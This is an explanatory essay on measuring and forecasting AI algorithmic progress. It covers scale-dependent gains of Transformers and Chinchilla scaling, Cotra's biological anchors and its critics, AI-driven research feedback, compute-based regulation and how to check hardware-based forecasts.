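With the measured slopes, α/β is 0.72 and the gain grows as C^0.28. Suppose an LSTM needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss and a Transformer needs 12.7, a gain of 7.9. If the LSTM now gets 10,000 units, the gain rises by a factor of 100^0.28, or about 3.6, to 29. The Transformer can then match the LSTM's new loss with about 350 units. For the same improvement, the LSTM needed 100 times as much compute and the Transformer about 28 times as much.

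Better components inside a Transformer are like a smaller constant multiplier in a sorting algorithm's running time, while the Transformer itself is like a slower growth rate. As with sorting, there can be a crossover size below which the design that scales better performs worse. In speech recognition, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found exponents of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for Transformers, but the LSTMs were better when the models were small. By the same formula, the Transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM improves by only about 1.4× for each tenfold increase in compute in speech recognition, compared with 1.9× in text.

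### Other estimates of the Transformer's gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2017 and got a gain of 77× for the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-German system took 7.7×10^19 operations to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3×10^18, or 23 times fewer. This is only a rough check, because translation is a different task and the earlier systems were not all LSTMs, but it supports a large gain at budgets well above those in the experiments.

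Ho and colleagues had found a gain of only 7.2×, with a range from 3.3× to 46×, and almost no change with scale. The difference comes from their formula, in which the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. If the Transformer's advantage grows as runs get larger, that growth appears in the formula as progress over time. Versions they tried in which the slopes could change fitted the data nearly as well. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record alone whether the gain grew with time or with compute, which is why the experiments matter.

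The shallow slope applies to LSTMs from before 2017, and a newer relative, the xLSTM, does much better. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, their xLSTM models reached a lower loss than ordinary Transformers for the same number of operations. An xLSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length of a passage, which leaves more compute for a larger model. Most of these tests used passages of 8,192 tokens, where attention requires a lot of computation, while the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used 128 tokens.

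### Larger models or more text?

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text.

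Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that when compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla got 67.5% of the questions right on the MMLU test, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

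Kaplan's rule was wrong because of problems that were worst in small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the original experiments and then fixed one problem at a time. With the original settings, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues had corrected their own figure to 0.73.) The original count of operations left out the model's last layer, which accounts for most of the operations in a very small model, and including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. The warm-up period at the start of training was also too long for small models, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the training settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, in line with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the learning rate declined during training,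 but fixing that moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would save by switching rules, assuming that Chinchilla's formula for the loss is correct. Their equation gives almost no saving at 10^19 operations, 3.4× at 10^22 and about 7× at 10^23. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the rule until 2022 partly because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and finding it took many expensive runs.

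### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3×10^22 operations. Because gains multiply, the fair way to compare their contributions is to count doublings, which is the same as comparing logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 8.5 |
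| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller components | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The reconstruction leaves out better data, better tokenisation and many small inventions, which could explain the difference.

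At a small scale, such as training with 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 20. Hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves 32-fold in that time. Developers with the largest budgets have gained far more from the same published inventions than those with small ones.

The total of 3,360× is very sensitive to the gap between the two slopes, though. If that gap were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, a range that includes 22,000. The total also changed between versions of the paper, and the conference's listing still gives 6,930×. The share due to the two large changes was close to 90% in both versions.

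### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which method researchers use as their reference. Suppose a company never improves its design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, but each year trains a new model with 4.1 times as much compute, the average growth for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, for example from 100× to 163× after one year and 266× after two. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain would stay at 2×, so the measured progress would be zero.

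Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that the company's methods have not improved. If training budgets stopped growing, the gain over an LSTM would stop growing too, but a forecaster who looked only at the first calculation might expect software to keep improving by 63% a year.

Some gains may depend on scale more than the reconstruction assumes. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 operations and the other 20× at 10^20, while the reconstruction uses a constant 2×. The gain from filtering training text may instead shrink with scale, since another paper cited there found that filtering helped small runs but harmed sufficiently large ones.

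### How far can small experiments be trusted?

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the idea of scale-dependent gains plausible but objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The experiments stop at around 10^17 operations, but the conclusions are about runs of 10^22. A slope that holds for tiny models may not hold for large ones, as happened with Kaplan's rule. That rule also came from careful experiments, many on models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The largest model in the newer experiments had only 29 million.

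The LSTM's slope is the weak point, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while many have spent years tuning Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper, though they found that adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size they tried. The short passages may bias the result in the opposite direction. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers gain most on later tokens, so passages of 128 tokens may hide part of their advantage.

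The researchers also ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total. In the swap experiment by Patel and Han, better text alone gave a 12× gain, which would more than cover the missing factor of 6.5. However, that experiment extended to 2025 and scored models on test questions instead of loss. The study doesn't cover post-training either. Forethought expects reasoning training to depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has published a clean measurement.

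Recent improvements in AI are harder to explain by scale. In early 2026, Ho observed in his review for Epoch AI that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If most software progress came from using old inventions with larger budgets, it should have slowed. He thinks better data more likely explains the improvement. This is a good reason not to apply the 88% to the years since 2023, but it does not affect the account of the decade before, when training budgets grew enormously.

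### Old inventions on new hardware

Bigger machines also make it easier to recognise a good idea. Sanderson and colleagues tested methods that they expected to help only at large scale. The methods made small language models worse, but the disadvantage shrank as the models grew. A laboratory that could afford only small tests would have rejected them. With a large enough budget, the better choice becomes obvious. For example, Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one.

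Ho and colleagues estimated that actual training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from software gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. That figure describes what happened, but software would not necessarily have improved 22,000-fold on the machines of 2014. Using an earlier version of the reconstruction, Forethought puts the software gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400×, but finds that the same inventions would have achieved only 155× if every training run had stayed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of that 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer.

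The remaining factor of about 140 needed both the inventions and the growth in hardware and spending. Similarly, half of the improvement in the SAT experiment appeared only when researchers changed both the solver and the computer. A study that tracks progress by date will count the factor of 140 as software progress, even though much of it came from companies buying more chips to run methods they already had.

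## How should a forecast count software?

A company can gain effective compute in three ways. Chips can get cheaper for a given speed, the company can spend more, and its software can improve. These gains multiply, so over any period

growth in effective compute = growth in operations per dollar × growth in spending × software gain

(A longer training run counts as spending here, because it uses more chip-hours.)

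Suppose a company spends the same amount on its largest training run every year for five years, while operations per dollar grow 1.3× a year. Hardware then contributes a factor of about 3.7. The rest depends on the rate of software progress:

| Software gain per year | Software gain after five years | Total, including hardware | Years to reach a 1,000-fold total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 10× | 39× | 9.4 |
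| 3× | 243× | 900× | 5.1 |
| 10× | 100,000× | 370,000× | 2.7 |

An error in the hardware rate matters much less. If operations per dollar grow by between 1.2× and 1.5× a year, the five-year hardware gain is between 2.5× and 7.6×, so the highest estimate is about three times the lowest. In the software column, the highest is nearly 10,000 times the lowest. The uncertainty within a single study can be even larger. Ho and colleagues, whose work is the source of the 3× figure, give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the time in which better software halves the compute needed. Over five years, halving every 22 months gives a gain of about 7×, while halving every 2 months gives a gain of about a billion.

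The formula works only if each gain is counted in one factor, and gains that depend on scale are easily counted in two. Suppose researchers measure software progress of 3× a year while training compute grows 4× a year, and the gain from existing methods grows as compute to the power of 0.4, which is roughly how the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with the Transformer's own compute. Growing compute then accounts for 4^0.4, or about 1.74×, of the yearly gain, and new methods account for the other 1.72×. If spending stops growing, cheaper chips still increase compute by 1.3× a year, but this raises the gain from existing methods by only 1.3^0.4, or about 1.11×. Software then improves by about 1.9× a year, or about 26-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing 4× a year can use the 3× figure, but should not add a further gain for larger training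 runs, because the 3× already includes it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast that includes all three factors. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast estimates when a developer could afford to train such a system as a single large model. That date depends on how much compute the training requires and how much a developer can buy, both of which change every year.

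To estimate the requirement, Cotra used the brain in six different ways. Epoch AI's guide to the model lists them, with the weight she gave to each:

| What the training compute should match | Median number of operations, using 2020 software | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
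| The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All brain activity since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. For the last row, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, with brains about as powerful as a tiny worm's.

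Cotra put most of the weight on the brain-sized networks. She assumed that such a network would do about as many operations per second of experience as a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. She then had to decide how long an example lasts. Checking a network's answer to a simple question can take seconds, but it may take months to see whether a business plan has worked. Longer examples need more compute, and Cotra considered example length the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

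All these figures assume the software of 2020. Cotra expected better software to halve the requirement every two to three years. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and, after 2025, spending on the largest training run to double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed programs would run at about a third of the hardware's peak rate, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the hardware side of her model. The result was an 8% chance that someone could afford the training before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

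### Did the software rate delay the date?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that Cotra was nearly right about hardware and spending but badly wrong about software. She assumed software progress of roughly 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means tripling each year.

Her main evidence was the image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed had halved every 16 months. She also knew of a similar trend in planning software, where running times on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months. But she chose a slower rate because those researchers could work directly on a well-defined benchmark, which nobody could do for a transformative model that did not exist yet. She acknowledged that this part was weak, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

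A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the rate of software improvement matters. Suppose that in 2025 the training requires a million times as much compute as anyone can afford. Under her assumptions about prices and spending, the training becomes affordable in about 16 years if software improves by 30% a year, and in eight if it improves 3× a year.

However, Cotra also put a ceiling on the total software gain, between tenfold and 100,000-fold depending on the anchor. If the ceiling is 1,000-fold, software improving at 3× a year reaches it in just over six years, and the gap takes 11 years to close. The retrospective discusses only the rate, but a forecaster who corrects the rate and keeps the ceiling gets only part of the change.

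The retrospective also reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030. Besides changing the software estimate, he raised the growth of physical compute and the share of AI research that existing systems could already do. The new growth rates by themselves moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. The retrospective notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this does not confirm the model, since that opinion could also be wrong.

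The starting point was also uncertain. According to a comment by David Schneider-Joseph quoted in *Open Thread 422*, Cotra estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by two and a half years if effective compute grows about 2.4× a year, as Cotra's assumptions imply, or by one year if it grows 10× a year.

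Another critic, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that her estimates of the requirement span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubted that they should make anyone much more certain about the date. Cotra allowed for that uncertainty but used single values for the software rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

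### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the method itself was wrong. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but they know very little about the other two. His example was Moravec's first forecast, from 1988, that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010 and that humanlike AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but humanlike AI did not follow.

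Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that humanlike AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they don't know how the brain computes.

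One difference between brains and chips is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones by doing their steps in turn. The reverse isn't always possible, because some steps need the result of the step before. A chip may therefore need far fewer operations than a brain for some tasks.

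One reply is that Cotra's figure can be useful even if people build a different program. Training a giant model is a brute-force method, and if it would work, the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit, because a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force method would work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models of the same general type have since become far more capable, which is good evidence against that prediction, although developers also improved the data and added reasoning training.

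The retrospective gives Yudkowsky credit for a different part of his argument. He expected AI before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or people would invent better ones. So far the first has happened, and no completely new approach has replaced large neural networks.

His objection applies most strongly to forecasts like Moravec's, which go straight from the brain's speed to a date, and less to a model that uses measured scaling laws and an explicit software term. But those additions don't make the brain a good measure of what a program needs. Epoch AI's simple model leaves the brain out. It estimates the computation required from scaling laws, then projects investment, hardware prices and software much as Cotra does. With its default settings, it also gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

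### What if AI does the research?

The rate of software progress depends on the researchers who produce it, although the forecast has so far treated it as a trend that continues by itself. AI now does some of this research, as it did with this autumn's new algorithms. If AI takes over the research, better software will make AI researchers faster or allow more of them to run, and they can then improve the software further.

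Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he divided research into many tasks and forecast when AI could do each one. The change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Whether the feedback speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, usually written r. Each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

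Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as efficient allows twice as much research per month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

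When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers, so progress slows. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which people call a software intelligence explosion. With r = 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out would eventually have to slow progress.

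Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI finds that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The estimates depend on the pace of software progress, which is uncertain. For example, if the total amount of research had doubled every year, software progress of 1.6× a year would mean r = 0.7, 3× would mean 1.6, and 10× would mean 3.3. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have argued that some estimates are too low because they assume only 3× a year. But if part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the estimates of r are too high because they attribute the effect of extra chips to research.

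#### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no additional chips might be unable to test most of their ideas.

Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, so that doubling both doubles the output, but doubling only the researchers multiplies it by 1.41. With a fixed number of chips, progress then speeds up only if r is above 2. Better software may weaken this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs, and better researchers may need fewer experiments. The limit may also matter less for improvements in data, though these might need large-scale tests too.

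Ho thinks the need for computing makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year if AI did the research.

#### Dividing the work

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a report by Phil Trammell on a different limit. Even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well anyone can divide and coordinate the work and combine the results. Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave this out.

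Amdahl's law describes the limit on how much a program can gain from extra processors, and the same reasoning applies to research. If 1% of a research project consists of steps that must happen one after another, adding workers can't make it more than 100 times as fast. Faster workers would still help, because they also shorten those steps. The effect of better software therefore depends on whether a laboratory uses it to run more AI researchers or to make each one think faster. Better ways of organising the work could also raise the limit, and AI might help to find them.

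There is still little direct evidence about this. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent Codex added code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This suggests that AI is helping them write more code, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI is finding better training methods. Ho and Parker Whitfill have called for experiments to settle such questions. Until someone runs them, a forecaster can show the result with and without feedback and state the value of r.

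### Limits on training compute

Some rules use training compute as a rough sign of risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites two examples, the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. A compute limit is easier to check than a model's abilities, but it becomes less effective as software improves.

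Suppose a government is worried about an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today, and requires special checks for any training run of that size. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, a developer can reach the same ability with about 4×10^24 operations after three years, well below the limit. The more relevant rate here is 16× a year, the median that Scher found for catching up with existing models, and at that rate the developer needs only about 2×10^22 operations.

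The price falls even faster, because hardware also gets cheaper. If the first training run costs $100 million, software progress of 3× a year and hardware progress of 1.3× a year bring the cost down to about $110,000 after five years. With software progress of 1.6× a year, the cost is still about $2.6 million.

The government could lower the limit each year, but the limit would then cover many more developers, including some whose models pose little risk, and the government would have to monitor smaller groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which data centres keep records of what their chips do, and inspectors confirm that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose those hours provide a tenth of the operations needed to train a dangerous model. If software efficiency triples each year, the same number of hours will be enough in about two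 years, even if nobody adds chips or hides more work.

### Will smaller developers catch up?

Software progress helps both small and large developers, but large ones can also keep increasing their budgets. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap between them closes depends on how one measures ability.

One useful comparison is between a leading developer whose spending grows exponentially and a small one whose budget never changes. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better software. If performance is measured on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the small developer eventually catches up because the leader can't improve past the maximum. The leader can stay ahead permanently if the scale has no maximum, as with the length of the tasks a model can complete.

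Suppose a task has many steps and both developers' models start with a 10% error rate per step. Hardware improves 1.3× a year and software 3×, and the leader also triples its spending each year. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

| Years | Small developer's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference (percentage points) | How many times longer the leader's tasks can be |
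|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.23% | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 0.43% | 0.034% | 0.4 | 13 |

After 15 years, a programmer who checks every step will hardly notice the difference, but one who wants a model to work alone for as long as possible will still have good reason to pay for the leader's model.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, as long as the score changes smoothly and never falls when compute rises. Without a maximum, it generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. The proofs don't establish how long the gap takes to close, and it may widen for years first. They also depend on some software progress reaching everyone. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, small developers will take longer to catch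 up.

For dangerous abilities, the choice of measure affects which policies can work. If a model only has to be good enough to guide a novice through making a weapon, small developers will eventually reach that level, and restricting a country's access to chips only delays when it gets there. If the danger depends on outperforming someone else's defences, the leading developer's advantage may last. A government might then worry less about small developers and more about the power of a few large ones.

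### Checking a hardware-based forecast

Suppose someone predicts that in 2031 a $2,000 computer will do a programmer's job, because it will have a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. A reader can check a forecast like this without being an expert on chips.

A forecaster should first specify exactly what the computer will do and how reliably. Doing "a programmer's job" could mean finishing a day's work correctly half the time or 99% of the time. If a task consists of independent steps that are equally likely to go wrong, a model that completes tasks of a certain length 99% of the time can complete tasks about 69 times as long half the time. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore predict very different years if they require different levels of reliability.

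The forecast also needs a program. If one already does the job on a larger machine, the reader can ask how much compute and memory it uses and how far both would have to fall. If the 10^15 comes from an estimate of the brain's computing speed, nobody has shown that any program can do the job at that speed, or that the job requires that much.

The next step is to replace the peak rate with the rate the program is likely to achieve. For a language model serving one user, memory bandwidth usually sets that rate, so a computer with half another's peak rate but twice its bandwidth could be faster.

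Forecasters should give an interval for the software trend and describe what it measures. A rate for copying existing models is useful if a program already does the job in a data centre, but not if no model can do it yet. If the program needs to become 1,000 times as efficient by 2031, progress of 3× a year from the end of 2026 would make it only 81 to 243 times as efficient, depending on the month in 2031, while 10× a year would make it at least 10,000 times as efficient. A forecast that holds at one rate but fails at the other should not give a single year.

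Finally, a forecast may count the same improvement twice. A software trend from years when budgets grew rapidly may not continue on a $2,000 computer. If AI already helped researchers during those years, the trend includes some of that feedback, and adding all of it again would make the forecast date too early.
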